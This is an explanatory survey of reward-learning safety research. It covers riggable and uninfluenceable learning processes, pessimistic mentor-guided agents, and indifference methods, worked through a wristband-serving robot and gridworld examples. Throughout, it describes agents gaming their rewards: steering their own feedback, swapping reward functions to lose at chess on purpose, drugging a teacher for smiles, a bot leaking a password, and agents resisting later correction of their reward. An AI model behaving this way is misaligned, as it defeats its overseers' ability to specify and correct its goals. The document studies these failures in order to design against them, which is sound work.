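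In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any permitted true reward might fall, even if the actual one would still improve. The designer must also supply the bound $\theta$. If it is too large, the only harm is lost reward, but if it is too small, the result can be as bad as without stopping.

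A commenter on a blog post about the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. The commenter argues that optimising a proxy does little harm if it is nearly right everywhere, but that in the classic cases the proxy stops being even roughly right once behaviour changes. One of the researchers replies that their angle, $\theta$, gives all states and actions equal weight, so two rewards can look close on familiar behaviour and still be far apart. This answers the objection to the theorem but makes $\theta$ harder to estimate, because familiar behaviour may not reveal the difference. For example, bands and adulthood seemed almost interchangeable while the doorman gave out the bands.

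The probabilities already given are enough to calculate the angle for the wristband robot. This calculation is in neither paper. It covers only the wristband decision and assumes that the robot always serves whoever has a band. If the intended score includes the deductions for ID checks and penalties, the angle is about 49 degrees. A robot that picks among its three options at random begins with an intended score of −0.167. If the rule uses the exact angle, it ends training when the robot gives bands to about 80% of those who look adult and 80% of those who look young, for a score of about 0.

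Without the rule, the robot goes on to band everyone and still scores 0, so there is almost no fall to prevent. The specified reward favours a band almost equally for both groups, so the steepest route never comes near banding by looks, which would score 0.167. If the designer doesn't mind ID checks and counts only adults served minus minors served, the angle is more than 90 degrees. Training then lowers the intended score from the first step, from 0.17 for the random robot to 0.005, so it would be best not to train at all.

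### Pessimistic agents

Another approach keeps the proxy unchanged but makes the agent treat unprecedented actions as dangerous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers enough of its most probable world models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, then chooses the action with the best worst-case result across them. The agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, a trusted person or policy.

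Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieve something similar with a simpler design. They start from AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment, gives shorter models more weight, and maximises expected reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. After long experience of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying anything new and could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value drops to −1 or below. If $L$ is 1,000, the mentor takes over once the agent sees about a 0.2% chance that the reward will be $-L$ from now on.

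The agent also hands over to a mentor at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. These periods let the agent learn from the mentors without exploring on its own. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. The number of exceptions among the first $T$ steps grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$.

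Their safety guarantee concerns events that a short program can recognise from the history. If the shortest such program for an event $E$ has $K(E)$ bits, and

$$L \geq 2^{K(E) + C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the reward-maximising part of the agent never brings about $E$ before a mentor has done so. The designer doesn't have to think of $E$ in advance, because the guarantee covers every event that is simple enough. But each extra bit doubles the required $L$, and an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an $L$ of at least $10^{30}$ times $2^C$.

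No one has run experiments on the agent yet, and it can't be computed exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen expect even the computable variant to be very slow. The agent can't tell harmful novelty from useful novelty, so it may never achieve results that require doing something its mentors have never done. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

In principle, this design would stop the wristband robot if the mentor is a doorman who checks every ID. "Giving out a band without an ID check" is a short description, and the history shows whether it has happened. With a large enough $L$, the robot would not do this until the doorman had. The guarantee can't directly cover "giving a band to a minor", because the history doesn't include anyone's age.

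The protection is weaker if the doorman checks only people who look young. Unchecked bands are then normal, and the event to avoid becomes "an unchecked band for someone who looks young", which takes more bits to describe and so needs a larger $L$. If he also gives unchecked bands to a few young-looking regulars, he sets a precedent, and each exception weakens the protection a little. A larger $L$ can restrain the robot until there have been many such exceptions, but the specified reward still favours giving everyone a band.

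## Learning processes that the learner can steer

The drink reward depends on bands, and the robot decides who gets them. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* makes this kind of dependence precise. Let $I_X^{\pi}(h)$ be the expected value of the indicator variable $I_X$ for an agent that has seen the partial history $h$ and follows policy $\pi$ from there. The event $X$ is *unriggable* if

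$$I_X^{\pi}(h) = I_X^{\pi'}(h)$$

for every history $h$ and every pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

At the venue, the robot's policy can set the probability of "has a band" anywhere from 0.005 to 0.995, so this event is almost as riggable as an event can be. The probability of "is an adult" is 1/2 under every policy.

The definition must also hold partway through an episode. When an attendee looks adult, the probability that they are an adult is 2/3. An ID request will move it to 1 or 0, but the probability-weighted average is still 2/3. If the robot gives a band instead, there is a 1/300 chance of a penalty, which proves that the attendee is a minor. Without a penalty, the probability rises slightly, to 200/299, and the weighted average is again 2/3. So the robot can choose how much it learns about someone's age, but it can't choose which way its estimate moves.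 The post *Learning and manipulating learning* calls this conservation of expected evidence.

### From events to reward functions

The same distinction applies when an agent is unsure which reward function it should follow. Systems that learn a reward from people usually learn it first and optimise it afterwards. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that does both at once. People can then correct the reward when the agent finds an exploit, but the agent can also influence their feedback to raise its score.

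In their framework a *learning process* $\rho$ is any rule that takes a complete history and assigns a probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ to each candidate reward function $R$. The term is very broad. An agent that writes its own reward function on the ground and then reads it has a learning process too. Whatever the rule, the agent's score is the average of the candidates, weighted by their final probabilities:

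$$R^{\rho}(h_n) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n)$$

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy doesn't affect the expected mixture of reward functions, from any point in the episode onwards. With two candidate reward functions, the agent can't make either more probable on average.

A stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*. Here the reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, through some fixed rule $\eta$, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in:

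$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The symbol $\xi$ stands for the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible environments at the start. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the conservation rule holds for evidence about a fixed fact.

### A child asks for career advice

A child is choosing between banking and medicine, and can ask either its mother or its father. The child treats the first answer as final. Its reward function gives 10 if the answer is "banker" but only 1 if it is "doctor", because a banker's rewards are easier to get. Whether the child can steer this process depends entirely on what it believes about its parents.

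| Belief about the parents | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about the right career, and asking either of them reveals it. In the last row, the child chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask, so it learns nothing from the answer. It asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1.

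It is less obvious that the child can influence the process in the middle row, since the chances are the same as in the first. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, there would be a fixed probability in this world that banking is the right career. But that probability would have to be 1, because a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and also 0, because a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine. This is impossible, so the child's choice of which parent to ask determines the right career in this world.

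A more careful learning procedure can be more riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must learn whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a guard at random and treats the answer as final, it may learn the wrong thing, but it learns about a fact it didn't choose. If it first works out which guard is honest and commits only to that guard's answer, it can manipulate the process. Suppose it is nearly certain that the red guard is honest and will say "cake", but "death" would be easier to maximise. It can then stop investigating just short of certainty, or force the guard to say "death".

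### A forum bot with a password

A learning process can also become riggable when the agent gains a new ability, even if the rule stays the same. *rigging is a form of wireheading* (wireheading means getting reward by interfering with whatever issues it) describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the secret parts of a forum if they have a right to be there. To check that right, the bot can send users one fixed message asking them to type in a password. So far there is nothing to rig, because whether a user knows the password is a fact that the bot can discover but not change.

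Once the bot can send any message, its best policy is to tell every user the password and admit them all. This happens because the bot, like the robot with its wristbands, can now produce the evidence it was supposed to check. A reader of the post cited Goodhart's law, since knowing a password is a poor proxy for having permission. That is true, but the proxy was just as indirect when it worked well, before the bot could send free messages.

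### Losing at chess on purpose

Unriggability is convenient because it is a condition on averages that a designer can check with algebra, but an example from Armstrong and colleagues shows why it isn't enough. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin flip determines its colour. On heads it plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black and its reward function gives 1 if white doesn't win. Before the coin lands, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions without changing the colours.

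The agent gets white's reward function on heads without the swap and on tails with it. Both outcomes have probability 1/2, so the process passes the test for unriggability. But after the swap the agent earns its reward whenever its own side loses, and losing is far easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, ignoring draws, an agent that plays to win would average a reward of about 0.5, while one that swaps and then gives its pieces away can expect nearly 1.

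The test doesn't detect this because it checks only the probability of each reward function. The swap keeps those probabilities the same but changes which colour goes with which reward. Requiring the learning process to be uninfluenceable would rule out the swap, at least if the coin is ordinary, because heads would then have to correspond to the same reward function with or without the swap.

### When unriggable processes are also uninfluenceable

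Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The two processes have the same expected reward function after every complete history and give the agent's observations the same probabilities. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. *Learning and manipulating learning* adds that this equivalence may require environments that are "impossible".

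A later post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, explains the result with a story about a ghost. Suppose that, instead of the parents answering independently, a ghost with its own opinion about the child's career possesses whichever parent the child chooses and answers. The child still hears "banker" half the time from either parent, so the two stories give every history the same probability. But in the ghost story the child is learning a single fact, the ghost's opinion, which the child can't influence.

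The chess game can be retold in a similar way, though the paper doesn't do so. Suppose the agent's reward function is fixed in advance and the coin's result depends on what the agent does. If the function is white's, the coin lands heads without the swap and tails with it. If the function is black's, the results are reversed. Both cases are equally likely, so the coin still lands heads half the time, and every history leads to the same reward function as in the original game. The swap now changes the agent's colour instead of its reward function. This process is formally uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps and loses on purpose because its expected rewards are unchanged.

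The theorem shows that a designer can describe an unriggable process as uninfluenceable by allowing strange enough environments, such as one with a coin that anticipates the reward. This doesn't make the process safe, because uninfluenceability offers protection only if the facts it refers to are real.

Real facts also make a process more robust to new information. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that when the child's parents are independent, the process is unriggable only while "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as probable as the reverse. If the child reads in the mother's diary that she favours banking, asking her will certainly give "banker", while asking the father will give it half the time, so the child can steer the result by choosing whom to ask. In the ghost's version, a diary would change the child's expectations about both parents equally.

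Armstrong and colleagues also restore unriggability algebraically, by choosing a default policy and adding a correction to the reward function after any action that would shift the average. For the child who has read the diary, let $R_b$ and $R_d$ be the reward functions for a banker and a doctor, and let asking the mother be the default. The correction after asking the father is $\tfrac{1}{2}(R_b - R_d)$. If he says "banker", the child's reward function becomes $\tfrac{3}{2}R_b - \tfrac{1}{2}R_d$, and if he says "doctor", it becomes an equal mixture of the two. These average to $R_b$, the same reward function the child would get by asking the mother. However, a child whose father says "banker" now loses points for anything that a doctor would earn points for, which neither parent asked for.

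### Accepting less under every candidate reward

A riggable process can lead an agent to act wastefully by any standard it might end up with. In the earlier example, the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career is right, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have earned one point more in either case, 10 instead of 9 if banking is the right career and 1 instead of 0 if medicine is.

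Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable exactly when the best policy does it under some relabelling of the process's reward functions. A relabelling keeps the links between histories and candidates but replaces the candidates with other reward functions in a way that preserves weighted averages. A riggable process therefore doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. The original career example is riggable, but its best policy sacrifices nothing because asking either question loses no reward, whereas with the one-point penalty added, the best policy does make such a sacrifice.

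A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes a worse case. An agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the heroin, it sees the person's ecstasy and concludes that giving was worth 5 and that asking would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person says no, and the agent concludes that giving would have been worth −1 and that asking was worth 1. Asking is better under either reward function, but the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives the heroin.

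The commenter finds it odd that the agent knows beforehand how each action will change its mind. An ordinary learner who could foresee the change would already have changed its mind. An agent with a riggable learning process instead treats the foreseen conclusion as a reason to choose the action that leads to it.

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these effects on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money is on the square to the north and a stethoscope is on the square to the south. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent. An agent that asks neither parent gets an equal mixture of the two reward functions.

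The agents learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for each action in each state and revises it after every step. There were only 36 states, one for each combination of twelve squares and three possible beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). Episodes lasted at most ten steps, and the agents explored at a rate of 0.1. The researchers repeated the training 1,000 times for each setup.

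The paper compares a standard agent, which uses the learning process as described, with a *counterfactual* agent, which uses what it would have learned under a fixed default policy. It explains the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If the reward will go into the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write it itself. But if the goal is the reward that would have been in the envelope had nobody turned the agent on, the agent again can't change its goal by writing a note. On the grid, the default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the correct career is whichever one she would name.

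| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reward | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, both agents know what the mother will say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money in one turn. The standard agent first takes four extra turns to walk to the mother and back, because its rule counts her answer only once she has given it. It therefore sacrifices reward under both candidates.

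When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Until it asks, its reward function gives half its weight to the banker's reward, so it takes the money and scores 4.9 by its own measure. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, and acts on his answer even though the mother would disagree half the time.

How badly this third result reflects on the standard agent depends on the researchers' choice to make the mother the authority. If the default policy had been to visit the father, the standard agent's answer would have been correct and its true score would have been 5.2. The second row doesn't depend on this choice, since both parents give the same answer and the agent still evades it.

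All these values can be worked out by hand. The runs also show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the evasive policies on a grid with very few alternatives. They don't show how often a large model with a learned reward would find similar policies.

### A fixed reward can still be a bad one

A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* agrees with the paper's aims but considers its mathematical route "most likely a dead end". The commenter gives the example of a learning process that, after every history, assigns probability 1 to a reward function that counts how often the agent's human teacher smiles. No action can change which reward function applies, so the process is unriggable and, by the paper's definition, also uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to drug the teacher to get more smiles.

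The robot's drink reward shows the same gap. As a single formula, it is uninfluenceable, because nothing the robot does changes the formula. But we can equally describe it as a process that "learns" from the wristband whether a served drink is worth +1 or −1, and that process is riggable. The robot earns the same points and gives everyone a band under either description. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can't tell from the combined reward function $R^{\rho}$ whether the process behind it is riggable.

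Uninfluenceability is therefore a useful requirement only once the designer has separated the fact to be learned from the reward that depends on it. The commenter would like models that represent the teacher's state of mind separately from the rest of the environment, and finds some in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). That paper gives different design principles for two problems: an agent changing its reward function and an agent tampering with the function's inputs.

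### Correcting the reward later

The more serious difficulty arises when the designers want to change their minds. Suppose they put a reward in the envelope, start the agent, and find a mistake in the reward the next day. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process will keep maximising the original reward. If the designers had added "unless we write a new one", they could correct the mistake, but the agent would then have a reason to influence what they write.

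Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". To make a process uninfluenceable, people therefore need to do a great deal of rigorous work in advance, including defining "asking" and "parent". The indifference paper describes a similar limit, since a reward based on what would have happened under a default policy gives people no control over the agent in the actual world.

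In the first row of the grid experiment, the counterfactual agent takes the money without visiting the mother because it is certain of her answer. If that certainty came from a designer's error, and she would really have said "doctor", the agent would never find out, whereas the standard agent's pointless detour would have revealed the mistake.

How much it matters that a learner can steer its learning process depends partly on whether the values it is learning are already settled. A reader's comment on an earlier post, *uninfluenceable agents*, describes two positions. Optimists about value learning treat a person's values as settled when the agent starts, so the reward depends on a fixed fact by design. Pessimists reply that people construct many of their values over time through reflection, so a system that looks for them in the past will learn the wrong ones.

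Another reader objects that the values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, or nobody would have a reason to care how the reflection turns out. The first reader replies that caring about the reflection may be one of the narrower wishes people already have, like having a pleasant time or staying in control of their AI systems, and that views about how the universe should go in the long run come later. If so, an uninfluenceable process could work for the narrower wishes, but for the long-run views the designers would have to allow for later changes, and therefore accept some risk of manipulation.

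Armstrong replies that almost all learning processes involving human interaction have these problems. He thinks cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine helps a person while inferring the person's reward function, avoids them in principle but not in practice.

Another option is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews this literature, lists this among the conditions that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward process. A child who currently wants to be a doctor would then gain nothing by getting a parent to say "banker". But the child would also count a sincere change of advice as a loss, and so would have a reason to avoid hearing it. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether there is a compromise process that is "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify while it runs.

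## Rewarding the attendee's age instead of the wristband

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* fixes the drink reward by replacing "has a band" with events whose probability the robot can't change. A *policy counterfactual* rewards the robot according to the attendee's probable age. A *causal counterfactual* rewards it for drinks only when a human checks the attendee's ID, and *effective disbelief* makes the robot act as if the human always checked. The robot still loses a point for each penalty and each ID request under $R_a$.

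### The band that an ID check would have produced

The policy counterfactual rewards the robot for serving a drink if the attendee *would have had* a band had the robot followed some default policy $\pi_0$. The paper's default is to ask everyone for ID. This would be a poor policy to run, with an expected reward of −1, but the robot never has to run it because the designer uses it only to calculate the reward.

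The calculation has two steps. For each hidden starting state $s$, the designer works out the probability $I_X(\pi_0, s)$ that the attendee would end up with a band under the default policy. These probabilities are then averaged, with each starting state weighted by how probable the actual history $h$ makes it:

$$I_Y(h) = \sum_{s} \mu(s_0 = s \mid h)\, I_X(\pi_0, s)$$

Here the starting state is simply the attendee's age. If the robot asks for ID, an adult always gets a band and a minor never does, so $I_X(\pi_0, s)$ is 1 for adults and 0 for minors. The sum is then just the probability that the attendee is an adult, given everything the robot has observed. The new drink reward is

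$$R_d(Y) = I_d\,(2I_Y - 1)$$

A drink for someone who is an adult with probability 0.67 earns 0.34 points, whether or not they wear a wristband, while one for someone who is an adult with probability 1/3 loses a third of a point.

By Theorem 7, $Y$ is unriggable whatever the default policy. The first step of the calculation uses only the default policy, so the robot's real actions don't affect it. The weights in the second step are beliefs about a fixed starting state, and by the conservation of expected evidence, the robot can't raise or lower them on average. Armstrong and colleagues use the same construction to make any learning process uninfluenceable.

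Rewarding an agent according to its own estimate of a hidden fact is an older idea. Everitt and colleagues mention Bill Hibbard's "model-based utility functions", which he proposed in 2012 to address the problem of agents that feed themselves falsely favorable sensor data. They add that he showed how the idea solves the problem only in specific cases. The idea works for the wristbands because the robot's history includes its own actions, so a band it gave out without a check hardly changes its estimate of the wearer's age.

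### From two-thirds to 200/299

The estimate does change a little when an attendee who looks adult gets a band and keeps it. Of 300 such attendees, 200 are adults and 100 are minors. All the adults keep their bands, but the human catches one of the minors. That leaves 299 people with bands, 200 of them adults. In Bayes' formula,

$$P(\text{adult} \mid \text{looks adult, keeps band}) = \frac{\tfrac{2}{3}}{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{99}{100}} = \frac{200}{299} \approx 0.669$$

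The probability was 0.667 before, so keeping the band is very weak evidence of age. More frequent checks would make it stronger. If the human caught half of all mistakes, 50 minors would lose their bands and the probability would rise to 200/250, or 0.8.

### Why the robot judges by looks again

Proposition 9 says that a robot maximising $R_a + R_d(Y)$ gives bands and drinks to exactly those it believes to be adults. The expected rewards at the first decision, which follow from the paper's probabilities, are:

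| Attendee | Give a band | Refuse | Ask for ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks adult | 0.333 | 0.327 | −0.333 |
| Looks young | −0.007 | 0 | −0.667 |

When the attendee looks adult and the robot gives a band, nobody takes it away with probability 299/300, and the robot serves a drink worth 101/299 of a point. If someone does take it away, the robot gets a penalty, learns that the attendee is a minor, and serves nothing. The expected reward for giving the band is 101/300 − 1/300, or a third of a point. If the robot refuses the band, it will serve the attendee anyway, since a drink no longer requires one. The drink is worth a third of a point on average, but the expected penalty is 2/300.

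Giving the band is therefore better by 2/300 of a point. Half of that comes from the smaller risk of a penalty and half from what the robot may learn. The paper's proof relies on the same two effects. An action that might reveal something useful can't be worse for the drink reward than one that reveals nothing, because the robot can ignore what it learns. Giving a band to someone who looks adult may reveal a minor, whom the robot then won't serve, while refusing one can only reveal an adult, whom the robot would have served anyway. With someone who looks young, refusing is more informative and has the lower risk of a penalty.

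According to Everitt and colleagues, if an observation affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. The original reward gave the robot a point for seeing a band. Now the band matters to the drink reward only as a clue to the attendee's age.

The robot's average reward is 0.167, the mean of 0.333 and 0. This is also the intended score of banding by looks, after the deductions in $R_a$. The two agree because the probabilities in the formula are right. When a drink goes to an adult 67% of the time, a reward of 0.34 points averages the same as a reward of +1 or −1 based on the attendee's real age.

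### A third of the minors still get a drink

The repaired robot serves 67% of the adults and 33% of the minors, the same as any robot that hands out bands based on looks. Removing its incentive to hand out extra bands gives it no information about anyone's age. An ID check would provide that information, but it loses a full point.

The repair gives the robot a reason to get that information. Under the original reward, it wouldn't have asked for ID even if asking lost no points. An attendee who looks adult was worth 0.993 points without a check and only 0.667 with one, because a check can end with no band and no drink. Under $R_d(Y)$, the robot asks everybody for ID if a request loses less than a third of a point, and then no minor gets a drink. The paper doesn't state that threshold, but it follows from the table above. Checking IDs is worthwhile by the intended score below the same threshold.

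### Paying for drinks only when a human checks

A venue may want service to depend on the wristband itself, so that staff can stop the robot from serving somebody by taking their band away. This doesn't work under the policy counterfactual, because the robot relies on its estimate of the person's age. The causal counterfactual is meant for such cases.

It uses two events that the robot can't influence. $Y_0$ is the event that a human checks the attendee and finds a valid ID, and $Y_1$ that a human checks and finds none. Each has a probability of 1/200 at the start, whatever the robot does. The drink reward is

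$$R_d(Y_0, Y_1) = I_d I_{Y_0} - I_d I_{Y_1}$$

The robot usually can't tell whether a human has checked, because a check that confirms the robot's decision leaves no trace. The indicator variables then become small probabilities. For someone who looks adult and keeps a band, $I_{Y_0}$ is $1/100 \times 200/299$, so a drink is worth about 0.007 points.

The general method has three conditions besides unriggability:

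- $Y_0$ must never be more probable than the lowest probability of a band that the robot could bring about, and $Y_1$ never more probable than the lowest probability of no band.
- The combined probability of $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ must never fall to zero.
- Each event must be statistically independent of the reward that it switches on.

The wristband example meets the first condition exactly at the start. If the robot refuses everyone, 0.5% of attendees still have a band, and those are the adults the human checked.

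By Theorem 11, once it is certain whether the attendee has a band, the robot acts as if the band alone determined the reward. If the attendee has a band, the probability of no band is zero, so by the first condition $I_{Y_1}$ is also zero and the negative term disappears. The remaining term is the drink reward multiplied by the probability of $Y_0$, which is positive and doesn't depend on what the robot does next. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy, so the robot serves the drink. If the attendee has no band, only the negative term remains and the robot refuses.

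Proposition 12 also states that the robot gives out bands by looks. The paper's proof assumes that the drink is independent of the check, so the first decision can't affect the drink reward. But this assumption fails for a robot that serves everyone with a band, because every adult the human checks has a band and so gets a drink.

A direct calculation shows that the result still holds. When a human checks an attendee, an adult ends up with a band and a drink and a minor ends up with neither, whatever the robot did at the door. Attendees whom no human checks don't affect the drink reward on average. For an attendee who looks adult, the average drink reward is therefore 1/150 of a point whatever the robot first decides, so $R_a$ alone determines what the robot does.

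All this treats the human's check as a fact the robot cannot influence, even though it happens after the robot has acted. The paper justifies this by moving the check into the hidden starting state, so that an attendee arrives as, say, "a minor whom the human will check". *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (2018) proves that this is always possible, because any model with chance events has an equivalent in which chance determines only the starting state, and everything else follows from that state and the agent's actions.

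A designer can also do without a real rare event. In what *Human Control* (2023) calls causal indifference, an agent that might receive a shutdown instruction plans for a weighted mix of worlds with and without the instruction, and ignores how its own actions affect which world occurs. The robot would plan its first decision as if half the attendees were going to have bands whatever it does. It would then be planning with a false model, whereas the human's checks really happen.

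### Acting as if a check always happened

Effective disbelief changes which cases count, which the paper illustrates with a coin toss. Someone who is certain that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will someone with accurate beliefs who knows that if the coin lands heads, their final payoff will be the same whatever they bet.

Let $Z$ be an unriggable event that the designer wants the agent to treat as impossible, and let $c$ be any constant. The designer replaces the reward $R$ with

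$$R' = c\,I_Z + (1 - I_Z)\,R$$

After a history $h$, the expected value of $R'$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$c\,I_Z(h) + \big(1 - I_Z(h)\big)\,V_{\neg Z}(R, \pi, h)$$

where $V_{\neg Z}$ is the expected reward of an agent that is sure $Z$ won't happen. Since $Z$ is unriggable, $I_Z(h)$ is the same number for every policy. The policy that maximises the whole expression is therefore the one that maximises $V_{\neg Z}$, provided $Z$ isn't certain. This is Theorem 13.

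For the robot, $Z$ is the event that the human doesn't check. With $c$ set to zero, the robot's reward is $(1 - I_Z)(R_a + R_d(X_w))$, which is the original faulty reward, counted only when the human checks. The robot can therefore act as if the human will correct every wrong band, so it gains nothing by giving a minor the wrong band.

The proof of Proposition 14 rewrites this reward as the causal counterfactual's reward, except that an ID request loses only 1/100 of a point on average. For someone who looks adult, the expected loss is 1/300 for giving a band, 2/300 for refusing one and 3/300 for asking for ID. The robot therefore gives the band. By similar arithmetic, it refuses one to someone who looks young.

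That change affects how readily the robot will ask for ID if the designer reduces the deduction for each request. Under effective disbelief, the robot asks everybody once the deduction is less than a third of a point, as it did under the policy counterfactual. Under the causal counterfactual, the deduction has to fall below 1/300 of a point, because checking ID only saves the robot a rare penalty and doesn't change the drink reward.

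The constant $c$ makes no difference as long as $Z$ is unriggable, but it matters if the robot can summon the human or keep the human away. If the human checks an attendee who looks adult, the robot's reward averages a third of a point. The robot would therefore summon the human for every such attendee if $c = 0$, and always keep the human away if $c = 1$.

A closely related design judges plans by what happens *given* some event, but doesn't require that the agent be unable to influence that event. Armstrong calls this an "evidential" counterfactual in *All the indifference designs* and warns that the agent will make the event less probable if doing so makes the reward within it much larger. For example, a robot judged only by its results with checked attendees would arrange for the human to check only grey-haired guests. *The best value indifference method so far* concedes, in a reply to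 a reader, that the causal counterfactual doesn't have this problem.

*JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events* explains why the false belief tends to wear off if it is programmed directly. An agent that gives zero probability to Kennedy's assassination will eventually settle on an explanation such as an undetectable, unrepeatable miracle that killed him. Its predictions about the future are then almost the same as everyone else's. Similarly, a robot that was certain that everyone would be checked would expect a penalty for one in three of the adult-looking people it bands, but would get one for only one in 300. It might conclude that the checkers overlook nearly every mistake, and go back to giving everyone a band. Effective disbelief avoids this conflict with the evidence because the robot's beliefs stay accurate.

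### Choosing the wrong default policy

The paper doesn't test its repairs on harder versions of the example. The variants in the rest of this section are new unless a source is named.

Suppose the designer of the policy counterfactual chooses "give everyone a band" as the default instead of "ask everyone for ID". Under that default, an adult would always have a band and a minor would have one 99% of the time, so $I_Y$ is at least 0.99 for everybody. A drink is then worth at least 0.98 points even if the robot knows that the customer is 15. The robot still hands out bands by looks, to avoid penalties, but it serves everyone at the bar. In the paper's model, this includes minors whose bands the human has just taken away. Theorem 7 still applies, since the robot can't influence $Y$, but $Y$ now depends very little on age.

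A default of banding by looks is less harmful at first sight. An adult would end up with a band 67% of the time and a minor 33% of the time. If $p$ is the probability that the attendee is an adult, a drink earns

$$2(0.67p + 0.33(1-p)) - 1 = 0.34\,(2p - 1)$$

This is positive exactly when the attendee is more likely than not to be an adult. The robot makes the same decisions as before, but its incentive is about a third as large.

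However, the answer depends on how the model represents chance. The calculation above uses a person of the same age whose looks are drawn again at random. In the equivalent model where chance acts only at the start, each attendee's looks are fixed, and the reward depends on whether that attendee would have received a band. A tall 15-year-old who looks adult almost certainly would have, so the robot gains by serving him even after it has seen his ID. $Y$ is unriggable in both models, so the designer needs some other reason to choose between them.

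### A drunk adult loses his band

Staff take an adult-looking man's wristband because he has had too much to drink. No penalty follows, so the robot can tell that the reason wasn't his age. Under the policy counterfactual, its estimate of the probability that he is an adult stays at about 0.67. Serving him a drink is still worth 0.34 points, so the robot does.

The causal counterfactual is supposed to prevent this, but it fails with the paper's two events, which depend on whether the attendee has a valid ID. The drunk man may be an adult whom the human checked earlier, so $I_{Y_0}$ is above zero even though he has no band. He can't be a minor the human checked, because the robot would have received a penalty. So the robot serves him here too. The first condition fails in the new situation because $Y_0$ is now more probable than a band.

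The designer can restore staff control by defining the events in terms of the band rather than the ID. $Y_0$ becomes "a human checked this attendee, who now has a band", and $Y_1$ becomes "a human checked this attendee, who now has none". This works as long as the robot has no influence over whom the staff consider drunk. The drink reward then matches the one under effective disbelief, which depends on the actual band without any redefinition.

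### When the robot knows who will be checked

If the human checks every hundredth guest and the robot can count, the robot knows that nobody will check the other 99. For those guests, $I_{Y_0}$ and $I_{Y_1}$ are both zero, which violates the second condition, and no penalty is possible. Under the causal counterfactual and effective disbelief, the robot's reward is the same whether it serves a minor or refuses one. It has no incentive to serve minors, but a tip worth a thousandth of a point per drink would make it serve everybody.

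*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a designer can always make an agent indifferent to something by editing the model it plans with. Deleting every reward from the model would achieve this. Keeping the agent's behaviour useful is harder, and with 99 out of 100 guests, this robot's usefulness would depend on how it breaks ties.

The policy counterfactual works better here. If no check is possible, the robot is indifferent to who gets a band, but it still earns points for drinks only by serving people who are probably adults.

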